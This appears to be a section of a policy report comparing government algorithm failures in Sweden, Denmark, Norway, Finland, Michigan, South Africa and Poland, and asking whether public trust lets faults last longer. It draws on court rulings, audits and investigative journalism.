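On 30 April 2020, parents in Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city, went online to see which schools their children would attend that autumn. Hundreds of children had places on the opposite side of the city's large river from their homes, some with a journey of an hour. Charlotta Kronblad, a former lawyer who researches digital transformation, was one of the parents and describes the events in a chapter of *Algorithmic Rule*, edited by Vinge and Fjaestad (2025). For over a decade, children from her son's primary school had moved on together to the same large school, but his classmates now had places in eight different schools.

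That spring the city had replaced its administrators' spreadsheets with software. Under Swedish law, children get a place at the school their parents chose unless this would keep another child out of a nearby school. Courts have held that distance means walking or cycling distance, but the software measured straight-line distance instead. It also gave too little weight to parents' choices and had the wrong addresses for some schools.

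Suppose a school has one place left. Anna lives 1 km away in a straight line, but across the river, so her journey is 9 km. Bo lives 2 km away on the same side as the school and can walk there in half an hour. The software uses the straight-line distance and gives the place to Anna. Bo then gets a place at a second school, where he displaces a third child, who may displace another. Because the software allocated all the places at once, ignoring the river could affect families who lived nowhere near it.

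*Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (2020), a press release from the City of Gothenburg, gives preliminary figures for a school allocation that covered about 12,000 pupils. Of those who had stated a preference, 13% got none of their chosen schools, up from 4% the year before, although parents could now list five schools instead of three. About 875 people appealed and about 2,500 asked for a transfer.

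Many of these parents objected. By these figures, roughly 1,400 children got none of their choices, so if all the appeals came from that group, about six in ten of them appealed. Kronblad recalls that the parents told one another there must have been a mistake, and expected the city to correct it as soon as they pointed it out. So they seem to have complained partly because they trusted the city, like the person in the earlier model who doubts a decision but thinks well of whoever will hear the objection.

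The fault was also unusually easy to see, because parents knew where the river was and could compare their cases with their neighbours' over the long weekend.

### Quick detection, little repair

The city apologised on 20 May, less than three weeks after it had published the placements, and began to offer new places to pupils whose schools were too far away. By the standards of Robodebt or the Dutch affair, this is an extremely short detection time. (The city's auditors confirmed the cause in March 2021, after ten and a half months.)

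But most of the affected children stayed where they were. The city mainly offered new places to pupils who lived beyond its own distance limits (about 8 km for the oldest pupils). It also promised that nobody would lose a place they wanted to keep. That promise was considerate towards families who were happy with the result, but it made the chain of displacements impossible to undo. If Bo's second school was 6 km away, he had no claim to a new place, even though he was there only because of the error.

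In July the city decided about 2,100 transfer requests, some from families with other reasons for moving. It offered about 500 pupils a new place and refused the other 1,600, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Grundskoleförvaltningen är klar med ansökningar om skolbyten* (2020). Kronblad wrote in a 2025 article for the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS) that about 700 children had to spend all their lower secondary years at the wrong school. The Stockholm School of Economics' page for a *Tech seminar* (2022) gives the number initially misplaced as over 1,000. The two figures are compatible, but an exact count would require rerunning the allocation with the right distances.

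The Gothenburg case therefore fits poorly with the last step of the complacency hypothesis, that faults do more harm because they last longer. The authorities acknowledged this fault almost at once, yet much of the harm lasted three years.

### Why nobody at the city looked

The school authority went ahead with the program even though headteachers and the software's developers had warned that it used straight-line distances. Citing the auditors' findings, Kronblad reports that the authority made only a few spot checks before publishing the placements, because it feared that administrators might be tempted to change individual decisions. The person who formally made the decisions had not seen them.

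This fear had some basis. An outside review, summarised in Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020), found that parents, managers and politicians had put improper pressure on individual caseworkers, although none of the pupils in its sample had wrongly got a place as a result. But staff can read a list of placements without being allowed to change it. Sorting the placements by walking distance would have shown hundreds that broke the city's own rule.

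The auditors gave the school board their most serious grade of criticism (Göteborgs Stad, *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad*, 2021). By then the school authority had drawn up a plan to reorganise its staff, bring its placement rules closer to the law and keep politicians better informed (Göteborgs Stad, *Skolval 2020*, 2020). In the following year's allocation, the share of pupils who got none of their choices fell from 13% to 5% (Göteborgs Stad, *Beslut om skolplacering i förskoleklass och grundskola*), although fewer parents had stated a preference.

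Kronblad blames the city's trust in software, not the public's trust in the city. She writes in the FEPS article that the city was "blinded by technological trust", and in her chapter that it had blind faith in a system it did not understand. In their research, she and colleagues at the Stockholm School of Economics offer a different explanation, that organisations ignore information that is inconvenient or does not fit their view of the world. This explanation fits the case better, because the authority had received two warnings and avoided looking at the results.

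### The burden of proof

In May 2020 Kronblad sued the city. She asked the court to review the code and declare the whole allocation unlawful, not to move her son, since correcting one placement at a time would help only families who knew how to appeal. She argued in part that the city had fully automated the decisions, which Swedish law did not allow municipalities to do until July 2022.

The city answered that officials had made the decisions with the software's support, and that it had done its best to take parents' preferences into account. It submitted no evidence for either claim. Kronblad had asked the city for the code in about 20 emails but never received it. She submitted an analysis of the actual placements and inferred from them what the code must have been.

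The administrative court dismissed the case. It held that where the two sides disagreed about the facts, it was up to Kronblad "to disprove the claims of the authority", and that her analysis of the placements was not enough. To win, she would have needed the code, which the city would not give her. The court had a duty to investigate and could have asked for the code, but it never did. The court of appeal refused to hear the case. Kronblad then went to the Supreme Administrative Court and sent it the auditors' report, which supported her on the main points. That court also refused to hear the case, without giving reasons.

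A Dutch court had faced a similar problem a few months earlier, when the state would not disclose the risk model in SyRI. It treated the secrecy as a reason to rule against the state, whereas in Gothenburg the claimant lost because of the secrecy. Trust may have influenced the Gothenburg court, which accepted a public authority's account without evidence. But the court may only have applied the ordinary burden of proof, which does not require trusting the authority, and the ruling does not show which it was.

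Kronblad proposes to reverse the burden of proof when an agency has used an algorithm, and to let courts examine whether the code is lawful. One objection is that agencies would have to defend their software against every disappointed applicant. In this case, though, the defence would have taken very little effort, because the city could have handed over the code.

### The Swedish fraud model

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, began using machine learning in 2013 to find suspicious benefit claims, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. One of its models scored parents who claimed compensation for staying at home with a sick child. A high score led to an investigation, during which payments could stop. The parents did not know that an algorithm had selected them.

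Officials knew of problems long before the public did. Lighthouse Reports (2024), a group of investigative journalists, lists three warnings:

- In 2016 a government committee on privacy called the practice "citizen profiling" and warned of extreme risks to personal integrity.
- In 2018 ISF, the inspectorate that supervises the agency, concluded that the model did not treat applicants equally. The agency rejected this and questioned the inspectorate's method.
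- In 2020 the agency's own data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal.

The journalists first asked the agency about its models in October 2021. Sweden has one of the world's oldest freedom of information laws, but the agency refused nearly all of their dozens of requests over the next three years, arguing that disclosure would help fraudsters. As a test, the journalists asked for figures the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it said these were confidential too. The journalists had sent similar requests in nine countries and found the Swedish agency the least transparent by a large margin.

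The inspectorate eventually released the data behind its 2018 report, although the agency had refused to release the same dataset. The data covered 6,129 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The random sample is the most valuable part because it shows how often people in different groups make mistakes when they haven't been selected by the model.

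Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet compared opposite groups:

| Group | Times as likely to be selected | Times as likely to be wrongly selected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women, compared with men | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Foreign background, compared with Swedish | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Income below the median, compared with above | 3.0 | 3 |
| No university degree, compared with a degree | 3.3 | 3 |

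"Wrongly selected" refers to people who had made no mistake in their applications. The data do not distinguish honest mistakes from fraud.

The agency could have cited another finding from the same analysis, that the model was right 1.2 times as often when it selected people with a foreign background as when it selected people with a Swedish background. Both findings can be true. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each of two groups, and the model selects 100 from the first and 40 from the second. If 60 of the 100 and 20 of the 40 have made mistakes, the model is right more often when it selects people from the first group (60% against 50%), but it also leads to investigations of twice as many innocent people in that group (40 against 20). Statisticians disagree about which of these matters more, and often no model can equalise both measures across groups.

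The result for women does not depend on that choice. The model selected women more often than men and was slightly less accurate when it did, although women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men.

After the 2018 criticism, the agency designed a fairness test, but it is unclear whether the agency ever used it. The test compares each group's share of the people the model selects with that group's share of a random sample. The model passes if the two shares differ by up to 30 percentage points and the larger is less than twice the smaller. If half of the random sample were women, the model could select almost four women for every man and still pass. The model passed overall when the journalists ran the test on the 2017 data.

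The agency justified the model and the secrecy by the scale of fraud, which it put at 800 million kronor a year in this benefit alone. It reached that estimate by checking a random sample of applications and counting each one with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, without finding out whether the parent had intended to cheat. The agency would not explain why it chose two days as the threshold. About a quarter of the faulty applications meet it, but only about 6% would meet a threshold of four days.

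Anders Viseth, who oversees the agency's fraud algorithm, told Lighthouse Reports that being selected puts nobody at a disadvantage because an investigator, not the software, decides each case. Green warned about this kind of reassurance in his study of human oversight. Viseth also overlooks the delay an investigation causes. A parent who has just lost several days' pay may need the money before the investigator has finished.

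### What the regulator did

In June 2025 the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry into the model, citing the journalists' article as one of its reasons (*Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*). The agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier and had no plans to bring it back. IMY then closed the case in a two-page decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), without stating whether the model had been lawful.

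The agency told Computer Weekly that it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's new AI law, and that it now receives data on absences directly from employers. That may well be true, but the outcome resembles what Human Services tried to achieve in Australia when it dropped the debts of people who sued. The practice ended in the case at hand without a ruling from anyone with authority, so other Swedish agencies with similar models did not learn whether they may use them.

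It is hard to say how long detection took, because the inspectorate identified the unequal treatment after five years, but the agency withdrew the model only after about twelve and never accepted that it was faulty. In 2026 the inspectorate published a new report on automation and AI in social insurance. It found that agencies could automate more steps but that politicians may expect too much, and it made no recommendations to the agency, according to Försäkringskassan's reply.

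Journalists also exposed an earlier Swedish failure. AlgorithmWatch's *Sweden* reports that the employment service's software wrongly stopped payments to as many as 70,000 unemployed people, and that the service acknowledged the problem after the broadcaster SVT investigated. The service promised to correct every case if the person got in touch, which would have left out anyone who trusted the original decision and so had no reason to contact it.

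### Denmark's "wonder list"

Udbetaling Danmark, the authority that pays most Danish benefits, runs many more models than anyone has found in Sweden. It reportedly had about 60 in 2019. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) describes how they work. The authority merges registers on residence, family, housing, income, tax, health and car ownership. The models then flag people whose circumstances suggest fraud or error and add them to a list for investigators. Officials call it the "wonder list" because something about each case makes them wonder.

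Several models look for unusual living arrangements, such as an atypical household for a couple who claim to live apart. Another, the "Model Abroad", estimates the strength of a person's ties to other countries, since some recipients may have moved abroad without telling the authority. It gives priority to people with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Amnesty considers this direct discrimination. It also argues that the models amount to "social scoring", which the EU's AI law bans.

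The authority denied this. It said that its checks have a clearly defined purpose, are proportionate, comply with Danish and EU law, and aim to ensure that people receive the right benefits.

Amnesty has shown that the models could discriminate, but not how often they do. The authority gave Amnesty redacted descriptions of a few models and refused access to code and data. It also said that it holds no demographic data on the people it has scored and overwrites old lists of high-risk cases. If so, the authority can't test its own models for bias either. The Swedish journalists could reach their findings only because an inspectorate had once collected the necessary data, and Denmark has no equivalent dataset. According to Amnesty, the Danish data protection authority also lacks the power to investigate proactively, and the law doesn't require agencies to tell people that an algorithm flagged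 them.

Two other cases in Amnesty's report make the common claim that Danes rarely distrust state surveillance look less certain. In 2018 the municipality of Gladsaxe tried out a model that used more than 200 indicators to predict which children were at risk. The trial provoked a public backlash over privacy and ended in 2019. Also in 2019, the employment authorities dropped an algorithm that predicted long-term unemployment, after a journalist and academics found that it used people's origin and discriminated. Danes do object to surveillance, at least when they hear about a specific system and can imagine their own children in it.

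Benefit recipients may keep quiet out of fear rather than trust, and complaint statistics do not show the difference. Amnesty had trouble finding people willing to talk about being investigated, because they feared retaliation by the authorities. It interviewed six recipients and held discussions with twelve disabled people, far too few to represent 2.4 million recipients.

Errors in Denmark's property valuations, like those in Gothenburg's school places, were easy for the people affected to notice. In September 2023 the tax authorities published preliminary valuations from a new, largely automated system, and homeowners and newspapers quickly found absurd ones, including very different land values for neighbouring plots. Every owner received a valuation and had a fair idea of what the house was worth. Homeowners as a group are also better placed than benefit recipients to get a minister's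 attention.

### Norway's misreading of European law

One of the worst Nordic welfare scandals of recent years did not involve an algorithm. NAV, the Norwegian labour and welfare administration, required people on sickness benefit and two related benefits to get permission before travelling abroad. European rules that had bound Norway since June 2012 did not allow this requirement for travel within the European Economic Area. NAV nevertheless demanded repayment from more than 2,000 people, and courts convicted dozens of fraud and sent some of them to prison. The government announced the mistake on 28 October 2019, more than seven years after the rules took effect.

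An official inquiry led by the law professor Finn Arnesen concluded in August 2020 that the failure extended to the ministry, NAV, prosecutors, judges, defence lawyers and legal scholars, and that versions of the mistake went back to 1994. Its main explanation was that they had paid too little attention to European law. The Norwegian statute required recipients to stay in the country, and few people checked it against European law.

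Ignorance of the European rule explains this better than trust in government does. Defence lawyers, whose job is to doubt the state's case, missed the mistake too. They may have assumed that a large welfare agency must know its own rules, which would be a kind of trust, but even a lawyer without that trust would have had to know about the European rule to spot the mistake.

In 2017 the tribunal that hears benefit appeals began to rule against NAV, but NAV continued its practice for about two more years. Complacency is a better description of this period. The Australian government responded similarly to the tribunal rulings on Robodebt. A computer system would have applied the same wrong rule faster, and the courts would have been no better at noticing the error.

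### Finland's early objections

Finland is the counterexample, because its institutions objected to automated decisions before any scandal on this scale. In November 2019 the deputy parliamentary ombudsman, Maija Sakslin, concluded that the tax administration's heavy use of automated decisions lacked the legal basis that the constitution requires. It was also unclear which official was responsible for an automated decision. Parliament's constitutional law committee, which reviews bills in advance, had raised similar objections to plans for automated decisions on immigration and called for general legislation.

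The resulting law took effect in May 2023. It allows an agency to automate a decision only on certain conditions:

- The case must not require individual judgment, or an official must already have made the part of the assessment that does.
- The software must follow rules that people have written in advance on the basis of the law.
- The agency must tell the person that the decision was automated.
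- The person must normally be able to ask, free of charge, for a human to reconsider it.

The second condition excludes machine learning. A Finnish agency may let software refuse a benefit because the applicant's income exceeds a limit, but not because the applicant resembles people whom officials refused before. Agencies must also document their automated processes and formally approve them before use, so that someone is accountable for them.

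The law would not have prevented every fault described in this section. Gothenburg's program followed rules that people had written, and the rules were wrong. The Swedish fraud model only selected claims for officials to examine, and a Finnish agency could probably still use machine learning for that. But formal approval would at least have required someone in Gothenburg to sign a description of how the program measured distance.

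Sakslin and the committee asked whether the Finnish tax administration had legal authority to automate decisions as it did. That question arises even if every tax bill is correct, and their objections did not depend on victims or public distrust. This supports the rival view from the start of the report, that strong checks and high trust can go together, but it does not prove that the checks caused the trust. The timing also involved some luck, since the tax administration had been automating decisions for years before anyone raised the matter.

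### Complacency or ordinary failure

The faults came to light in very different ways, even though trust is high in all of these countries:

| Fault | Could the people affected see it? | Who identified it first | Time to official acceptance | Main explanation in the documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gothenburg school places | Yes, at once | Developers and headteachers, then parents | Under 3 weeks | Trust in technology, and ignored warnings |
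| Swedish fraud model | No | The inspectorate | Never accepted; withdrawn after about 12 years | Secrecy and weak accountability |
| Norwegian benefit rules | They saw the penalty but not the legal error | The appeal tribunal | 7 years and almost 5 months | Neglect of European law |

One fault in Sweden lasted three weeks and another lasted twelve years. Trust in government can't explain the difference, since both happened in the same country. Whether the victims could see the fault explains it better, although this rests on only three cases. None of the documents names the public's trust in government as the cause. Vinge and Fjaestad write in their introduction that most AI scandals have not really been about technology, and they blame democratic institutions that were unprepared or did not take responsibility. Their account describes ordinary administrative failure and would fit Australia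 equally well.

The strongest Nordic evidence for complacency concerns the courts and regulators. Three Swedish courts had the chance to examine Gothenburg's code and did not, and IMY closed its case without a ruling. The inspectorate's criticism of the fraud model was public in 2018, but the agency kept using the model for seven more years. A more suspicious press and parliament might have made a scandal of it sooner. However, the privacy committee, the inspectorate and the data protection officer all noticed the problem. None of them could order the agency to stop, and more distrust would not have given them that power.

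Known cases also leave out any faults that went unnoticed. If complacency were complete, nobody would complain, no journalist would ask, and the fault would not appear in any table. The Danish models may be accurate and fair, or they may have been wrong about the same groups for a decade. The way to find out is to investigate a random sample alongside the people the model selects, record who is in each group, and let outsiders compare the two. The Swedish agency used this method in 2017 and then tried to keep it confidential.

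## Comparing countries: trust, oversight and how long faults lasted

The cases so far come from Australia and from European countries known for high trust. To see whether faults last longer where trust is high, we also need cases from places where it is lower. We use three, from Michigan, South Africa and Poland, and courts have ruled on all of them.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to find fraudulent claims for unemployment benefits. The agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators, according to Gilman's *Code and Consequences* (2026). The agency was short of money. It had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor general had found that it was failing to collect fraud penalties (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance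 Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024).

MiDAS had two main faults. It spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks, so someone who worked for six weeks and then claimed benefit for seven seemed to have earned money in all 13. Robodebt later made the same mistake with annual income. MiDAS also put a questionnaire in the person's online account and recorded fraud if no answer came within ten days. It searched claims up to six years old, and many of those claimants no longer had a reason to check their accounts. The agency then demanded up to four times the original benefit, plus interest.

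*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a Michigan Supreme Court decision, describes Grant Bauserman's case. In December 2014 the agency told him he owed $19,910. He objected in time through its website, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. In September 2015 it declared its decisions void.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had taken part, or about 44,000 false findings of fraud in total. The 93% error rate that many accounts quote comes from an earlier review of some of the cases. In most of the reversed cases, people had received too much money but had not intended to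 cheat.

The 44% is a poor result for human review. Staff may have received the harder cases, so we can't tell how many errors they prevented. But they often let through the computer's main mistake, wage averaging. It had played a part in 72% of the reversals when the agency was about halfway through rechecking the staff's cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

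Legal aid offices heard from baffled claimants almost at once, and by 2014 appeal judges had seen enough cases to alert the agency. Its managers complained to a senior hearing-system official, who pressured the most critical judges. In August 2015, facing a class action, press coverage and pressure from the federal government, the agency stopped letting the computer decide alone. A month later, FOX 17 (2015) reported that staff had rechecked 7,328 disputed cases and upheld 582.

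Compensation took much longer. The state's supreme court ruled in 2022 that victims could claim damages for a breach of the state constitution, and a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (2023), a federal appeals court held that two of the agency's supervisors were not liable because the remaining claimants had not shown a breach of clearly established law.

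### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic. It now pays 370 rand a month, about $23, to adults with almost no income. The social security agency, SASSA, checks each application automatically against government databases and bank records. Since April 2022, SASSA has accepted only online applications and has relied on the bank records when they conflict with the databases.

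The bank check counts every deposit as income. If a woman receives 700 rand to buy groceries for a neighbour, she is over the monthly limit of 624 rand and loses the grant. The databases are out of date, so they can show a job or a course that someone left long ago. People could appeal, but they could not submit new evidence, so an appeal meant looking at the same faulty record again.

In October 2021, researchers at the University of Cape Town made a rough estimate, based on the age of the unemployment data, that the checks wrongly rejected 35% of eligible people, or about 4.5 million. At an appeal hearing in 2026, the organisations challenging the system said that the database had a 33% error rate and that 99% of applicants' appeals failed (Roberts, 2026).

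It is tempting to blame the software for the fall in the number of recipients, as Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) does. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. But the government had also cut the income limit from 595 to 350 rand that April, and the High Court attributed the fall to the stricter criteria in general. (The limit rose to 624 rand later that year, after another lawsuit.)

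The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants went to court in July 2023 and won in January 2025. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Twala found both checks unreasonable and unfair. The government's side accepted that the databases were unreliable and that the appeal process was too narrow, and SASSA had called the bank check a "blunt instrument" in its own reports. The judge concluded that the government kept the checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money.

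The government appealed, which suspended the ruling (Daily Maverick, 2026). *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not decided it three months later. About eight million people currently receive the SRD grant.

More suspicion would not have helped much here, because the government already knew about the errors and defended the system anyway.

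### Poland's scoring of the unemployed

From May 2014, Polish job centres asked unemployed people 24 questions and used software to sort them into three groups. The group determined what help they could get, and about a third of them were in the group that got the least. Officials could overrule the software, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2015 that they did so in roughly one case in 200. The ombudsman took the matter to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in June 2018 that the government should have put the rules for the scoring in a statute, not a ministerial regulation. The government abolished the scoring in 2019.

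The ruling concerned the legal basis and not the accuracy of the scores, much like the early objections in Finland.

### How much people trusted these governments

MiDAS is a doubtful example of a low-trust case. In 2015 the Pew Research Center found that 19% of Americans trusted the federal government always or most of the time, but MiDAS belonged to the state of Michigan. Gallup polls of those years found that about six in ten Americans had at least a fair amount of trust in their state government.

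In South Africa, 27% of people trusted parliament and 38% trusted the president in a 2021 survey by Afrobarometer, a research network. Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion survey, found that only a minority of Poles tended to trust their government when the scoring began. Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands were well above the European average for trust throughout the 2010s, according to the European Social Survey.

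Australians' trust in government can fairly be described as middling when Robodebt ran, so the scheme can't serve as an example of what high trust does. In the Australian Election Study, 26% said in 2016 that people in government could be trusted, and 25% said so in 2019, the lowest share since the question was first asked in 1969. The question produces low figures because respondents must choose between trusting people in government and thinking they look after themselves. In Gallup's World Poll, Australia was close to the average for rich democracies. The OECD's 2025 survey found that a majority of Australians trusted their government, but relying on that later result would wrongly place Robodebt-era Australia among high-trust countries.

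### Detection times

The table brings the cases together. The warnings are the first clear ones from outside the agency, and some of them were not public.

| Fault | Start | First outside warning | Official acceptance | Detection time | Who exposed it | Trust at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan, MiDAS | October 2013 | 2014 | August 2015 | 1 year 10 months | Legal aid lawyers, appeal judges, press | Low for federal government, higher for states |
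| South Africa, grant checks | May 2020 | October 2021 | January 2025, under appeal | 4 years 8 months | Researchers, campaign groups | Low |
| Poland, scoring | May 2014 | By 2015 | June 2018 | 4 years 1 month | Digital rights group, ombudsman | Low |
| Australia, Robodebt | July 2015 | December 2016 | November 2019 | 4 years 4 months | Claimants, charities, tribunal members | Middling |
| Netherlands, repayment rule | By 2009 | 2016–17 | October 2019 | About 10 years | Parents, ombudsman, journalists, MPs | High |
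| Netherlands, risk model | 2013 | 2017 | July 2020 | About 7 years | Childcare businesses, data protection authority | High |
| Sweden, school places | April 2020 | Before publication | May 2020 | 20 days | Parents | High |
| Sweden, fraud model | 2013 | 2016 | Never; withdrawn in 2025 | About 12 years to withdrawal | Inspectorate, journalists | High |
| Norway, travel rule | June 2012 | 2017 | October 2019 | 7 years 4 months | Appeal tribunal | High |

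The median fault lasted about four years in the three lower-trust cases and more than seven in the five high-trust ones, which at first sight supports the complacency hypothesis. The only exception is the Gothenburg school places case.

However, chance could easily produce this difference. If we shuffled the eight detection times at random between the two groups, leaving out Australia, the lower-trust cases would come out at least this fast, judged by rank, about one time in eight. If Michigan counts as high-trust, which Gallup's figures make reasonable, this rises to one time in three. Even these odds overstate the evidence for a difference, because two of the high-trust cases come from the Dutch benefits office and two from Sweden, so they are not really independent.

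The cases also differ in ways unrelated to trust. MiDAS produced about 2,000 false findings of fraud a month, each with a large bill. The Swedish fraud model selected about 420 people a month in 2017, and many of them probably never knew anything unusual had happened. A system that hurts more people, and more visibly, is likely to be exposed sooner under any government.

Some of the dates are debatable too. The South African figure is two years and nine months if counted from the regulations of April 2022. If the government wins its appeal, there will be no official acceptance. The Norwegian fault goes back to 1994 if the earlier versions of the misreading count.

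### Faults that nobody found

The table can only include faults that somebody found, which can make it misleading. In an invented example, two countries each have ten faulty systems. In the first, auditors and journalists find eight of them, including some obscure ones, after five years on average. In the second, people find only the two most glaring, after one year. A table of known scandals would make the second country look better, with fewer faults found sooner, even though eight of its faulty systems are still running.

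A long list of scandals may therefore be a sign of good oversight. Sweden's fraud model is in the table only because an inspectorate examined it and journalists followed up. A country with neither would have no cases to list, even if its systems had similar faults.

Newer systems cause a similar problem. A fault that began in 2020 can't yet have lasted seven years, so known faults in recent systems will tend to look short-lived.

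The table also overrepresents rich countries. Gilman cites an investigation in India, where algorithms wrongly recorded slum dwellers as car owners and living pensioners as dead, and thousands of people lost food rations or pensions. Even when people proved their entitlement, officials often accepted the algorithm's result instead. India is poorer than any country in the table, and polls regularly find high trust in its government, so we shouldn't assume that the missing cases are mostly from low-trust countries.

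### Trust and formal oversight

If good checks produce trust, as the rival view holds, countries with strong oversight should also have high trust, and broadly they do. The World Justice Project (2025) ranked Denmark, Norway, Finland and Sweden as the top four countries in its 2025 Rule of Law Index. The most relevant part of the index, "constraints on government powers", covers whether parliament, courts, auditors and the press can restrain a government. Denmark came first on that measure in 2021, according to CPH Post's *Denmark remains the world leader for rule of law* (2021).

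The correlation doesn't show whether trust or oversight comes first. The World Justice Project builds its index partly from the answers of 215,000 ordinary people, and those who trust their institutions may also rate the checks on them more highly. Some of the correlation could therefore come from measuring the same attitude twice. Australia also counts against the rival view, because trust in its government rose from 2021 to 2025 while its score on the index mostly declined. *Democracy dips as Australia slips in global law ranking* (Giannini, 2025) reports that the country fell two places to 11th in 2025 because of weaker checks and balances, and that its score has mostly declined since 2015.

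The index is also too general to be much use for judging oversight of software. Denmark ranks first, but its data protection authority can't investigate benefit algorithms on its own initiative, according to Amnesty International.

Countries rank differently on access to information. The Global Right to Information Rating scores the text of each country's law, and India and South Africa do much better on it than Denmark or Norway. Afghanistan was at the top for years. So better laws on paper don't go with higher trust, and they don't reliably get documents released, as journalists found when they asked about Sweden's fraud model.

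Public registers of algorithms should reduce the need for such requests, but they have been very incomplete. The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022. Two years later its Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government and found that only 5% were in the register. Britain made its transparency records mandatory for central government departments in 2024 and had published 33 of them by January 2025, according to parliament's Public Accounts Committee. Both registers have grown since. They are useful for looking up systems that agencies have chosen to disclose, but a system's absence from a register doesn't show that the government isn't using it.

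### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats AI that helps public bodies grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits as high-risk. Two of its duties address complacency directly. Agencies must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and the system's design must help those people stay aware of automation bias. Before using a system, a public body must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights, which groups it might harm and what happens if things go wrong.

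Both duties were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits. Under the original law, high-risk systems that public authorities already use do not have to comply until August 2030.

The Act also leaves out many of the failures in the table, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt and the Gothenburg program were of that kind, and MiDAS, which used "logic trees" according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), probably was too. An agency could comply with the Act and still average people's wages over weeks when they had no job, as Robodebt did. Only the Dutch and Swedish risk models in the table clearly used machine learning.

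### Checks that do not need suspicious citizens

Some checks work just as well when everyone trusts the government. The simplest is for an auditor to read a random sample of decisions every year. If 5% of a system's decisions are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one error. In MiDAS, 85% of the computer's own findings were wrong, so a sample of 50 would have included about 42 errors. Shortly after the launch, one person could have read that sample in a couple of weeks, before most of the victims received their letters.

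Agencies can also watch their own totals for sudden jumps. In one year Michigan's rate of suspected fraud rose fivefold, and its annual income from penalties went from $3 million to $69 million. Actual fraud among the state's unemployed is unlikely to have risen that much. A rule requiring an outside review after any such jump would have cost almost nothing.

Other useful checks discussed earlier are publishing tribunal rulings, reviewing the legal basis in advance as in Finland, and letting organisations challenge a whole system, as in the Dutch case against SyRI and in South Africa.

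Audits have two limits. First, auditors find the kind of problem they look for. Michigan's auditor general had been looking for uncollected money, and that search helped lead to MiDAS. Second, an audit can't make a government fix a fault that saves it money. In South Africa, even a lawsuit has not yet been enough to get such a fault fixed.

### Trust after the scandals

After the two biggest scandals, trust in government fell in the Netherlands and rose in Australia. In the OECD's surveys, Dutch trust fell by the same number of points from 2021 to 2023 and from 2023 to 2025. Australian trust rose in both periods, but more in the first, when a Royal Commission was exposing Robodebt in public hearings.

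We can't infer much about the effect of a scandal from either change. The OECD ran its first survey in 2021, after the Dutch government had resigned and two years after Australia had stopped averaging incomes, so it has no figures from before these events. Later events could also have affected trust. The Netherlands went through the end of the pandemic, high inflation and the collapse of two more governments, in 2023 and 2025. In Australia, the parties that had run Robodebt lost the 2022 election, and people tend to trust a government more when they have voted for it.

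Trust can fall sharply without any such scandal, as it did in Finland between 2021 and 2023, and it stayed near the lower level there. The OECD thinks the pandemic had raised trust to unusually high levels in many countries in 2020 and 2021, so part of the Dutch fall may be a return to normal. But trust across the countries with data for all three years had almost recovered by 2025, while Dutch trust kept falling. The childcare benefits affair may have contributed to that continued fall, along with two failed governments and other sources of discontent.
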